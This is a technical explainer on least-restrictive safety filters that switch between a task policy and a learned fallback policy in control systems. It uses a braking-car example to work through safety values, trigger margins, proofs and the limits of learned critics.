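# Least-restrictive switching between a task policy and a learned fallback policy

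## How the filter decides who is in control

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a controller proposes for a machine and changes or replaces any action that threatens safety. In one design, called least-restrictive switching, the controller acts freely until its next action could make a failure unavoidable. The filter then switches to a second controller whose only task is to avoid the failure. Control engineers developed this design around 2000 for aircraft and automated highways, where they could compute the limit of safe operation from equations of motion. For machines where this computation is infeasible, researchers have since trained neural networks to estimate the limit and to serve as the second controller.

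Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a safety filter into three components: a monitor that scores the present state and possibly the proposed action, a fallback policy, and an intervention rule that determines when and how the fallback acts. A policy is any rule that turns a machine's present state into an action. The filter supervises the task policy, which pursues a goal such as a fast lap or a firm grasp but does not itself ensure safety. The task policy may be a neural network, a hand-written program or a human driver. The fallback policy takes over to avoid failure. In each short control period, the filter reads the state x and sends one action a to the motors or brakes, and the machine moves to its next state, f(x, a).

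### The braking car

Suppose a car heads straight for a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v under full braking takes v²/(2·5) metres, so this car needs 10 m.

The failure distance g(x) depends only on the present state and is negative when the system has already failed. For the car, it is d, the gap to the wall in metres. On its own, g is a poor guide to when the filter should step in. At 8 m from the wall, g is still positive, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, call such states irrecoverable and give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb.

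The safety value V(x) takes the future into account. It is the smallest failure distance the system will ever meet from state x if it acts as safely as possible. The safest thing the car can do is brake fully at once, and the gap is then smallest where the car comes to rest, so

V = d − v²/(2·5).

At 10 m/s, V is 5 m when the wall is 15 m away, zero when it is 10 m away, and −2 m when it is 8 m away. Because V depends on the square of the speed, a car at 20 m/s has a V of zero when the wall is 40 m away.

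The maximal safe set is the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the car, these are the combinations of gap d and speed v where d is at least v²/10. V is positive inside the set, negative outside it, and zero on its edge, where the car stops with its bumper just against the wall. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) includes that edge in the set. The sign is a convention, and some authors reverse it so that large values mean danger.

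The safety critic Q(x, a) scores a proposed action a in state x. Its value is the smallest failure distance the system will ever reach if it takes action a first and acts as safely as possible from then on. (In reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and error, a function that scores actions is usually called a "critic".) The highest Q in a state equals V(x), and the ideal fallback policy always picks the action with that value. In the car example, this policy is full braking.

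### The state test and the action test

The switching rule appears in two forms in the literature, both using a trigger margin ε. The filter gives control to the fallback policy when the value is below ε.

- State test: apply the task policy's action if V(x) > ε; otherwise apply the fallback's action.
- Action test: apply the task policy's action a if Q(x, a) > ε; otherwise apply the fallback's action.

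Oh and colleagues give the state test with ε set to zero, and Sue and colleagues give the action test. Cao and colleagues write a single rule that covers both tests, with a monitor that optionally takes the action as an input.

The difference matters because a digital controller acts at intervals. When the car is 11.5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, V is 1.5 m. If the task policy coasts for one control period of 0.1 s, the car travels 1 m at constant speed and V falls by 1 m. If the policy instead accelerates at 5 m/s² for that period, the car travels 1.025 m and its higher speed increases its stopping distance from 10 m to 11.025 m, so V falls by 2.05 m.

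| Task policy's action | V one step later, in metres | State test, ε = 0 | Action test, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 1.5 | passes | passes |
| Coasting | 0.5 | passes | passes |
| Accelerating at 5 m/s² | −0.55 | passes | fallback takes over |

The state test allows all three actions because V is positive before any of them. If the car accelerates, V is already negative when the filter next reads the state. The fallback then brakes as hard as it can, but it is one step too late, and the car hits the wall at about 2.3 m/s. Coasting only delays the problem, because the state test allows another coasting step at V = 0.5, which brings V to −0.5. Oh and colleagues describe the filter as waiting until V(x) = 0, when the system is about to leave the safe set, but in a sampled system V can go from positive to negative between steps without being zero at any step.

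A larger margin fixes the state test but makes the filter override some safe actions. At 10 m/s, one step can reduce V by at most 2.05 m, so an ε of 2.05 m is enough. However, the filter then also overrides a coasting car at V = 1.9, although coasting would leave 0.9 m to spare. The largest possible loss grows with speed, reaching 4.05 m per step at 20 m/s, so a fixed margin large enough for the fastest car is too cautious for slower ones. The action test avoids this problem because Q already includes the effect of the proposed step, but it requires either a model that predicts f(x, a) or a critic that accurately scores actions the fallback would never choose.

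A filter is least-restrictive if it intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the maximal safe set. The action test with an exact Q and a margin of zero meets this definition, except when Q is exactly zero. It also keeps the system safe, as Sue and colleagues prove for their version of the filter. Any larger margin raises the intervention rate, the share of time steps on which the filter overrides the task policy. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a fixed threshold on the value of the proposed action as the existing practice for learned filters.

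The definition specifies when to intervene but not how strongly. If the car is at V = 0.5 and the task policy chooses to coast, the action test fails and the fallback brakes at the full 5 m/s², although half that would have kept V just above zero for that step. Oh and colleagues call the same design a "last-resort" filter because the task policy has full control up to the boundary, where the fallback overrides it completely. The abbreviation LRSF can therefore mean last-resort safety filter, as in *Safety with Agency*, or least-restrictive safety filter, as in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), which is about robot hands.

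### The safety Bellman equation

The car has a formula for V because its physics fits on one line. For most machines V has to come from a recursive equation, which Oh and colleagues give as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

The smallest failure distance from here on is either the present one or the smallest one to come after the best available action, whichever is lower. For the car at 11.5 m, g is 11.5 and the best action, full braking, leads to a state with V = 1.5, so the right-hand side is 1.5, as it should be. The version for the critic is

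Q(x, a) = min{ g(x), max over a′ of Q(f(x, a), a′) }.

A Bellman equation defines the value of a state recursively, in terms of the values of the states that follow. In reinforcement learning, it usually adds up rewards over time. The safety version takes a minimum over time instead, because one crash is a failure however well the rest of the drive went. Where wind or another driver can interfere, the problem becomes a game in which the controller maximises the value and the disturbance minimises it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this form.

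Learning V directly from this equation can fail. A learning algorithm starts from a guess at V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. This works reliably when the replacement is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor, so all guesses converge to the same answer. The safety equation lacks this property. If g never drops as low as −100, a network that outputs −100 for every state satisfies the equation, and further updates would never change that useless answer.

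Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used a discount to get round this. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the equation becomes

V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which states the equation for a given policy and with the opposite sign, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and the present failure distance is the final score. The discounted update is a contraction and has exactly one solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. The update no longer leaves the guess of −100 unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and g = 11.5, one update raises it to about −98.9, and later updates move it towards the right answer. For any γ below 1, the solution differs somewhat from the true V, and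 *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for changing the value's original meaning.

The algorithm trains the critic and the fallback together on recorded steps. For each step, it computes the target (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), Q̂(x′, a′) }, where x′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current fallback would take there, and the hat marks a learned network. It then moves Q̂(x, a) a little towards the target and adjusts the fallback towards actions with higher Q̂ values.

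The target uses the fallback's own choice of a′, so the critic learns the value of the current fallback, which may be worse than the best possible one. This value is the smallest failure distance the system reaches when it follows that fallback, and it is never higher than V(x). Suppose training produced a fallback that brakes at only 4 m/s². From 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 m to stop. At 11.5 m from the wall, V is still 1.5 because a better fallback could stop in time, but this fallback's value is −1.

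### From Simplex to learned critics

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later described the rule as rejecting any command that might lead to instability and accepting all others. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

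Sha's Simplex design switches to a simple controller before the machine reaches the edge of its admissible states, the region set by its operating limits. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper of the same title, explains that switching at that edge would be too late, like trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall. Simplex therefore switches at the edge of a smaller recovery region, an ellipsoid inside the limits. From any state in this ellipsoid, the simple controller will keep the machine within it and bring the machine back to its set point. Because the ellipsoid is based on what that particular controller can do, it may leave out states from which a more capable controller could still avoid failure.

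The maximal safe set and the term "least restrictive" came from another line of work, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which uses a model to compute the states a controller can keep safe. Lygeros and colleagues (1999), in *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, sought the whole class of least restrictive controllers that satisfy a safety requirement, so that a designer could then pursue efficiency within that class. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, construct such a controller explicitly. It allows any input inside the largest set of states it can keep safe against every disturbance. On the set's boundary, it allows only inputs that keep the value from falling, whatever the disturbance does. Their analysis is in continuous time, so the state cannot skip over the boundary between two readings. Their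 rule gives a set of permitted inputs, whereas later filters substitute a single fallback action. For the car, the two rules give the same result, because only full braking qualifies at V = 0.

Computation was the obstacle because, as Oh and colleagues note, solving for V on a grid of states takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) used a value computed from a simple point-mass model and placed a least-restrictive law around a controller that was still learning. Under this law, a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, learned to fly without crashing. Only the task policy came from reinforcement learning. Fisac and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the safety value and the safety policy as well, checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions,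 and went on to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

Other researchers developed a similar arrangement within reinforcement learning. According to the short account by Sue and colleagues, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL) trains a critic to predict the probability of a future failure and uses it to constrain the task policy. *Recovery RL* (2020) adds a separate recovery policy that takes over when a violation is likely, so the task policy only has to optimise the task reward. These critics don't output a distance in metres. The critic that Sue and colleagues train doesn't either; it sums rewards and penalties over an episode, designed so that zero still separates safe states from irrecoverable ones. A filter can test actions with any of these measures, but a margin of 0.5 on one scale has no equivalent on another.

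Sha's architecture used a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify, so its safety assurance did not depend on the complicated controller being reliable. A learned fallback, however, is itself a complicated controller, and the critic used to decide when to switch to it is usually trained in the same run.

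## What can be proved when the safety value is exact

The argument for a learned filter starts with two results about the exact value V, which the filter's networks only approximate. With V, the action test keeps the system in the maximal safe set forever, and no other filter that keeps the system safe can permit more actions. Both follow from the safety Bellman equation in a few lines.

### Why the filtered system stays safe

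After action a, the system is in state f(x, a), and the best it can achieve from there is V(f(x, a)). The equation for the critic therefore has a shorter form:

Q(x, a) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, a)) }.

Suppose V(x) ≥ 0 at the start and the filter accepts a task action whenever Q(x, a) ≥ 0. (Accepting Q = 0 removes the exception noted earlier for the strict test.) A minimum is never larger than either of its terms, so for every action

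V(f(x, a)) ≥ Q(x, a).

If the filter accepts the task action, Q(x, a) is at least zero, and so is V at the next state. If the filter rejects it, the fallback takes the action with the highest Q, which equals V(x), so V at the next state is at least V(x). Either way, the system stays in the maximal safe set, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The failure distance g is never below V, so it is never negative.

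The braking car is an example of the second case. If it starts with a gap of 11.5 m and a speed of 10 m/s, it travels 0.975 m during one period of full braking and slows to 9.5 m/s. The gap is now 10.525 m and the car needs 9.025 m to stop, so V is still 1.5 m.

Sue and colleagues prove their version by contradiction, for a critic that sums rewards. Suppose the system starts in the safe set and the filter's action takes it out. That action's Q would be negative, so the filter must have used the fallback, which means even the best action had a negative Q. The system would then have been outside the safe set already, which contradicts the assumption. One step of the proof assumes the reward for leaving the safe set is negative, although their reward stays positive until the system fails. The conclusion still holds, because the discounted penalty for failing outweighs any rewards collected before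 it.

### Why no safe filter can permit more

Suppose the system is in the maximal safe set and the filter rejects action a, so Q(x, a) < 0. The present failure distance g(x) is at least V(x), which is not negative in this set, so the negative term in the minimum must be V(f(x, a)). Every sequence of actions after a therefore ends in failure, so any filter that keeps the system safe must also reject a.

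The two results match the two parts of the definition of a "perfect" filter that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. A perfect filter always outputs an action that keeps the system in the maximal safe set, and it leaves every such action unchanged. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues also state that the policies that take only these actions form the largest set of policies that stay safe forever from any starting point in the maximal safe set.

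*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) proves a related result for a robot that follows a fixed field of velocities towards a target. The value V of a state is then the smallest clearance along the path the robot will follow from it. If a robot that starts in some obstacle-free set never leaves it, its path is clear, so every state in that set has V ≥ 0. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest such set only for that one motion policy, because they exclude states where the policy would collide but the robot could avoid the collision by swerving.

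### What the proofs assume

Proving that the filter is least restrictive requires the exact V and a fallback that achieves it, but proving safety does not. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) relays a general condition for safety. The system must start in a set that the fallback can keep it in, the filter must reject every action that fails its test, and the fallback's own actions must pass. The fallback that brakes at only 4 m/s² can satisfy this condition if the filter tests against that fallback's own value, d − v²/8. The car is then safe, but at 10 m/s the fallback takes over about 2.5 m sooner than a better one would.

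Both proofs assume that the filter receives the exact state. If a sensor reads 9 m/s when the car is moving at 10 m/s, the filter computes a V that is 1.9 m too high. The proofs also assume that f predicts the next state exactly. To allow for disturbances, designers replace V(f(x, a)) with its lowest value over all disturbances within an assumed bound. The safety proof then holds as long as real disturbances stay within that bound.

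The least-restrictive result is weaker under disturbances. According to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), a negative value means that every available control is unsafe against the worst disturbance. The system might still avoid failure under a milder disturbance, so the filter is least-restrictive only among filters that must withstand the same worst case. For random dynamics, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues similarly count an action as safe only if every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set, however unlikely some of those states are.

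Exactness is hard to achieve even without learning. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues computed the value on a grid for a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles. Their switching filter used the state test, but the blimp still cut slightly into the obstacles because the finite grid and time step delayed the switch until V was negative. For a wheeled robot, they switched at a value of 0.05 instead of zero. A critic learned with a discount factor also doesn't meet the definition of a safety filter in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025). The discrete-time proofs cover only the moments when the filter reads the state, and Wang and colleagues advise designers to also consider safety between those moments.

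### When to intervene and how strongly

A filter is minimally invasive if, whenever it intervenes, it executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. A least-restrictive filter need not have this property. When the car coasts at 10 m/s with V = 0.5 m, the switch brakes fully, whereas a filter that chooses the closest safe action brakes at about 2.47 m/s², which brings V to zero. Both filters reject the same proposals, so both are least-restrictive, but only the second is minimally invasive.

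A filter can also have the second property without the first if it chooses the closest action from a smaller set. If the filter allowed V to fall by no more than a tenth per step, it would override a coasting car at V = 1.9 m, just as the large trigger margin did. *Safety with Agency*, by Oh and colleagues, describes this as the usual drawback of smoother filters, which in general protect a smaller set than the maximal one. The paper adds that an exact V can be used to build a smooth filter on the maximal set, provided V is continuously differentiable.

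Borquez and colleagues compared two filters that use the same value function. Their analysis is in continuous time, so a filter needs to restrict the controls only at the edge of the safe set. The least-restrictive filter applies the safest control there, while the smooth filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe control closest to the proposed one. In their blimp simulation, the smooth filter used less control energy and changed its commands less abruptly, but it needed more computing time per step.

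The two designs differ only where several actions are safe at the edge of the safe set. The braking car has only one safe action there, but a robot passing alongside an obstacle may be able to go straight or turn away. In the wheeled-robot trial, the switching filter made the robot turn as sharply as possible because its fallback was designed only to raise the safety value.

### How an exact filter can block the task

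Suppose the car's destination lies beyond the wall and its task policy always accelerates at 5 m/s². Accelerating for one period at speed v lowers V by 0.2v + 0.05 m, so the exact filter accepts the action only when V is at least this amount. The car starts 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and moves as follows.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | V (m) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.5 | Fallback brakes for 0.6 s |
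| 0.6 | 6.4 | 7 | 1.5 | Task policy accelerates for 0.1 s |
| 0.7 | 5.675 | 7.5 | 0.05 | Fallback brakes for 1.5 s |
| 2.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Task policy accelerates for 0.1 s |
| 2.3 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0 | Fallback brakes for 0.1 s |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fallback holds the brakes permanently |

V never falls below zero, and the filter rejects only actions that would have made a crash unavoidable. After 2.4 s, the car is stationary with its bumper touching the wall. From then on, the task policy proposes the same acceleration in every period and the filter rejects it, so the car never moves again and the intervention rate is 100%.

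A minimally invasive filter wouldn't free the car. The safe action closest to full acceleration is no acceleration at all, so the car would stay where it is. Adding a reverse gear might not help either. Q is the smallest gap over the whole run, including the present gap of zero, so standing still and reversing both score zero and the ideal fallback has no reason to prefer one over the other. If it did reverse, V would rise, the filter would return control to the task policy, and the car would drive at the wall again. (A release margin would change the length of this cycle, and can cause blocking of its own.)

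The problem remains even if the wall has an opening a few metres to the left. The filter permits the task policy to steer through it, but nothing makes the policy do so. A different filter could override the policy early and steer the car towards the opening, which could prevent all the later interventions. That filter wouldn't be least-restrictive, because it would intervene while driving straight on was still safe. The least-restrictive proof compares the actions that filters permit in a given state and does not bound how often a filter intervenes over a whole run.

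The blocked car never reaches its destination, even though its filter intervenes only when the car is about to leave the safe set. This is a counterexample to Sue and colleagues' argument that their filter has minimal impact on the task policy's performance because it intervenes only at that point.

The motion can also be rough. In this run, at about 7 m/s, the command goes from full braking to full acceleration and back within 0.2 s. Wang and colleagues warn of this chatter when a task controller repeatedly drives the system towards the edge of the safe set. Neither proof limits how much the action can change from one step to the next.

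The proofs also don't guarantee a good return (the total reward a policy collects) when the task policy was trained without the filter and then frozen. Such a policy learned which actions bring high reward when the machine executes them as proposed, but the filter sometimes makes the machine do something else. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which policies unaware of the filter kept proposing unsafe actions and oscillated. Their own theorem, that a policy can reach the best return available to any safe policy, applies to policies trained with an exact filter in place.

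### Adding a guarantee of progress

In computer science, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) calls them "diametrically opposed", because liveness requires motion and safety may inhibit it. A safety proof therefore does not show that a robot will ever reach its goal.

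Borquez and colleagues use the same mathematics to build a liveness filter. They replace the failure states with target states and compute how close the system can get to the target before a deadline, despite the worst disturbance. The filter lets the task policy act freely until its next action could make the target unreachable in time. At the deadline, the value is the system's distance to the target, so a system that has stayed within the allowed set must have reached it.

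One test used a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second. The task controller failed on its own. With the filters, the rocket came very close to the pad but in most cases ended slightly outside it. The reported cause is the simulation's time step. With the switching filter, the rocket reached the pad once a margin of 0.1 was added to the trigger. The safety value in this test came from a neural network, so the guarantee for exact values didn't strictly apply.

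The liveness filter and the safety filter in that work are separate. A liveness filter alone could send the car through the wall to meet its deadline. Reach-avoid methods combine the two requirements by computing the states from which the system can reach a target without failing on the way. *Back to Base* (2025) develops such a filter for robots that explore freely but must be able to return safely to a base, such as a charging station, within a set time. This kind of filter would make the car turn towards the opening while there was still time to get through. If the wall had no opening, the car could not safely reach the target from any state in front of the wall, so the filter could offer no guarantee there.

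Some blocking comes from the design of the filter rather than the task. Filters that react only to the nearest obstacle surface can create a point where their correction cancels the pull towards the goal, and a robot approaching head-on gets stuck there. Vats and colleagues report that a filter based on the value of the whole path avoids these points. They tested it on five types of motion policy and on a seven-jointed robot arm. They assume that the original policy converges to a target outside the obstacles. If the policy's construction doesn't guarantee convergence, they add a progress condition that the filter may relax when it conflicts with safety.

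A pure safety filter can supervise any task policy for the same machine and failure states. To guarantee progress, a reach-avoid filter also needs the target and usually a deadline, and it must override safe actions that would make the car late.

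## What the proofs lose when the value and the fallback are learned

A learned filter replaces the exact Q in the proofs with a critic network Q̂, and the fallback that always picks the best action with a trained policy. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their filter loses its guarantee when the critic is not optimal. A large enough trigger margin can restore safety, but the filter is then not least-restrictive, because the margin also makes it refuse safe actions.

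### How large the margin must be

Let W(x) stand for the fallback's own value in state x, and W(x, a) for the same quantity when the system takes action a first and the fallback acts from then on:

W(x, a) = min{ g(x), W(f(x, a)) }.

While the fallback acts, W never decreases, because the rest of the fallback's path is part of the path that W(x) covers. When the task policy takes action a, W at the next state is at least W(x, a).

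Suppose the critic overestimates W by at most e, so that Q̂(x, a) ≤ W(x, a) + e. The action test accepts a only if Q̂(x, a) > ε, so W(x, a) > ε − e for every accepted action. If the margin ε is at least e, W is positive after every accepted action. When the test rejects an action, the fallback acts and W does not fall. A system that starts with W ≥ 0 therefore never fails.

The state test uses only V̂(x), the learned value before the action. If V̂(x) > ε, then W(x) > ε − e, but the accepted action may still lower W. If D is the largest drop that one step can cause, the state test needs a margin of at least e + D. For a car with ideal brakes at 10 m/s, D is 2.05 m. With an e of 0.5 m, the action test needs a margin of 0.5 m and the state test needs 2.55 m. But e may differ between the tests, because the action test scores the task policy's actions, which may be rare in the critic's training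 data.

This condition is weaker than accuracy. A critic that underestimates every state's value by 3 m is still safe to use, and so is one with large errors only at states the filtered system never visits.

Even e can be larger than necessary. If the critic reports 30 m where the fallback would really keep 20 m, the error adds 10 m to e but endangers nobody. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a tighter bound from Lin and Bansal, which counts only the states from which the fallback fails:

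δ = max{ V̂(x) : W(x) ≤ 0 }.

The fallback stays safe from every state with a learned value above δ, so a filter that can predict the next state can accept any action that leads to V̂ > δ. V̂ is at most e wherever W ≤ 0, so δ is never larger than e. Finding δ exactly would require checking every state. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) instead estimates it from random samples, which makes the guarantee statistical. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) likewise uses a statistical error bound to shrink the learned safe set before treating it as safe.

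The margin can make the filter reject actions from which the learned fallback could still rescue the car. Suppose the critic is always within e of the true value and ε equals e. The filter then rejects every action with W(x, a) ≤ 0 and accepts every action with W(x, a) > 2e. Between those limits, the result depends on the critic's error at that point. With e at 0.5 m, a car that coasts at 10 m/s from V = 1.5 m would have 0.5 m left, and the filter rejects coasting even if the critic scores it accurately, because 0.5 does not exceed ε. Where the critic is 0.5 m too low, the filter also rejects an action that would leave 0.9 m. Apart from the margin, the filter must reject actions after which only a better fallback could rescue the car.

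A margin of zero would be least-restrictive only if Q̂ had the right sign for every proposed action and the fallback could succeed from the whole maximal safe set. Even if the learned value is close to the true one, there may be no threshold that separates safe states from irrecoverable ones, though Sue and colleagues argue that there should still be one. If a safe state has a true value of 0.1 and an irrecoverable one has −0.1, errors of −0.2 and +0.2 reverse their order, so any threshold that excludes the irrecoverable state also excludes the safe one.

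### Discounting overstates safety

One source of overstatement is the discount factor γ that makes the safety Bellman equation learnable. Suppose the failure distance is 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. One step before the failure, the discounted value is (1 − γ)·1 + γ·(−1) = 1 − 2γ. Each earlier step multiplies the difference from 1 by another γ, so n steps before the failure the value is

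1 − 2γⁿ.

With γ = 0.98, the critic's value is −0.006 when an unavoidable failure is 34 steps away and +0.014 when it is 35 steps away, so the second state counts as safe. At ten steps per second, the critic gives at most 3.4 seconds of warning. A higher γ extends the warning to 68 steps at 0.99 and 230 steps at 0.997, the value that *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* uses for a robot hand.

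The error is always in this direction. If γ is read as the probability that an episode continues, episodes that end before the failure raise the discounted value. For the braking car, with γ = 0.98 and steps of 0.1 s, the discounted value is 1.3 m higher than V at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s it is 9.2 m higher, because the car needs twice as many steps to stop and travels further in each. A filter that waited for the discounted value to reach zero at 20 m/s would switch to the fallback 30.8 m from the wall, and the car would crash at about 9.6 m/s even with perfect braking.

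A heavier penalty for failure delays the point at which the critic loses sight of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how heavy the penalty must be when the critic sums rewards. An unsafe state there returns a reward of −C at every step, forever. If every unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, comparing the best unsafe return with the worst safe one gives

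C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest task rewards per step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.98, C must exceed about 1.03 when H is 35 and about 56 when H is 200. The designer has to know H in advance. Sue and colleagues avoid this assumption by making the penalty grow with the time t of the failure, as 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). With the same γ, the penalty is 50 at the start of an episode and about 1.2 million after 500 steps, so they have to limit the length of training episodes.

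Other methods change the equation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) learns the value over a bounded time horizon, which makes a discount unnecessary but means the value ignores failures beyond the horizon. Wang and colleagues note that for many systems this matters little once the horizon is long enough, because more time rarely changes whether the controller can escape.

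Discounting is less harmful when the fallback has to reach a target. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that any discount then gives a set inside the true set, so the error is on the cautious side. An episode that ends early has not reached its target, so it gets no credit. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value that assigns βᵏ to first arriving safely in a base set after k steps, with a discount β below 1. Whatever the discount, the value is positive whenever the policy has a chance of safe arrival. This requires a base set in which the designer already knows how to stay safe, such as standing still in front of the wall. The value is also small for distant arrivals. With β = 0.98, an arrival after 200 steps scores 0.018, and a network error of 0.02 is enough to hide it.

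A learned critic can also miss failures that are many steps away. *λ-Reachability* trained critics to predict whether a humanoid robot would fall or be hit by a ball under a fixed policy. In simulation, a discounted critic that updated each state's value from the next state labelled 49% to 60% of the states that led to failure as safe. A critic that learned from longer stretches of each recorded run mislabelled 0.2% to 6.5% of them. The paper attributes the errors to the one-step updates, which carry information about a failure back only one step at a time.

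However, the paper's comparison does not rule out discounting as a cause. The paper presents one of its one-step variants as undiscounted, and it did about as badly. But with the default setting, that variant ignores the predicted future with a probability of 1% at each update, which on average gives the same update as a discount of 0.99.

### A fallback that brakes too weakly

The trained fallback may also perform worse than the critic predicts. Suppose the critic learned V for a car that brakes at 5 m/s², but the fallback brakes at only 4 m/s². If the filter switches at V = 0, with the car 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the fallback reduces the squared speed from 100 to 100 − 2·4·10 = 20 by the time the car reaches the wall, so the car hits it at √20, or about 4.5 m/s.

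The weaker brake needs v²/8 metres to stop instead of v²/10, so the filter must switch v²/40 metres earlier, which is 2.5 m at 10 m/s and 10 m at 20 m/s. No single margin is right at both speeds. The following results show this for a filter that switches when V equals the margin.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Result with a margin of 2.5 m | Result with a margin of 10 m |
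|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | stops 1.9 m from the wall | stops 9.4 m from the wall |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | stops at the wall | stops 7.5 m from the wall |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | hits the wall at 7.7 m/s | stops at the wall |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 112.5 m | hits the wall at 12.6 m/s | hits the wall at 10 m/s |

A margin large enough for the highest speed would be safe at every speed. At 30 m/s, that margin is 22.5 m. At 5 m/s, the fallback would then take control 25 m from the wall, eight times the distance it needs.

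A critic that had learned the fallback's own value would need no margin at any speed, and training aims for that value. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, nevertheless warn that the learned value may differ from what the learned fallback achieves. They measure the overestimate by running the fallback from a sampled state and subtracting the result from the critic's prediction. (Both numbers include the discount, so the measurement doesn't reveal the error that discounting itself causes.)

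The training procedure can create such an overestimate even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true score of zero, and the critic's score for each is equally likely to be 0.5 m too high or 0.5 m too low. The higher of the two scores is +0.5 m three times out of four, so on average it is 0.25 m too high. With ten actions, the highest score is almost always 0.5 m too high. The fallback learns to prefer the actions with the highest scores, and the next learning target includes those scores, so the error can spread to earlier states.

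A mismatch also arises when the machine differs from the one in training. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters that learn the value inside a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed description of the robot's observations will change after each action. Even the failure distance g in these filters comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples of failure. A value that is exact for the world model can still be wrong for the robot. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² in the model but only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it is in the situation described above.

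The compressed description can also hide differences between states. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* points out that several real states may share one description, and that the learned value is not necessarily the value of the worst one. Its filter therefore treats the learned fallback as the safest policy available, but does not assume that the fallback is safe.

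### Scarce data and the filter's own influence

According to the work on adaptive conformal inference, fixed thresholds are unreliable for learned filters because the critic has little data on situations that are rare in its training set. If few of the recorded runs approached the wall fast, a margin that covers the critic's error on an ordinary approach may not cover it on a fast one.

The filter makes this harder by changing which states the system visits. When the fallback controls the car from the start, it brakes early, so the car is rarely moving fast near the wall. An unfiltered task policy reaches such states but often goes on to hit the wall. Under the filter, the task policy repeatedly takes the car to the edge of the safe set and the fallback takes it away, so the car spends much of its time where a small error in Q̂ changes the filter's decision.

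Changing the margin changes these states again. If a designer measures e with a margin of zero and then raises the margin to e, the filter switches earlier, and e may be larger or smaller in the states it then visits. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method, which collects data with one switching rule and then deploys another. They therefore add a second test, which evaluates the finished filter on complete runs.

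The robot-hand project addressed the mismatch during training by collecting the critic's data with the filter running. Half of the simulated environments used hard switching, and the other half used a smoother filter. The project also drew the filters' settings at random for each episode and added noise to the task policy's actions. The critic could then learn from the kind of mixture of task and fallback actions that occurs in use. However, the data depend on the task policy, so a critic trained this way may be less accurate with a different one.

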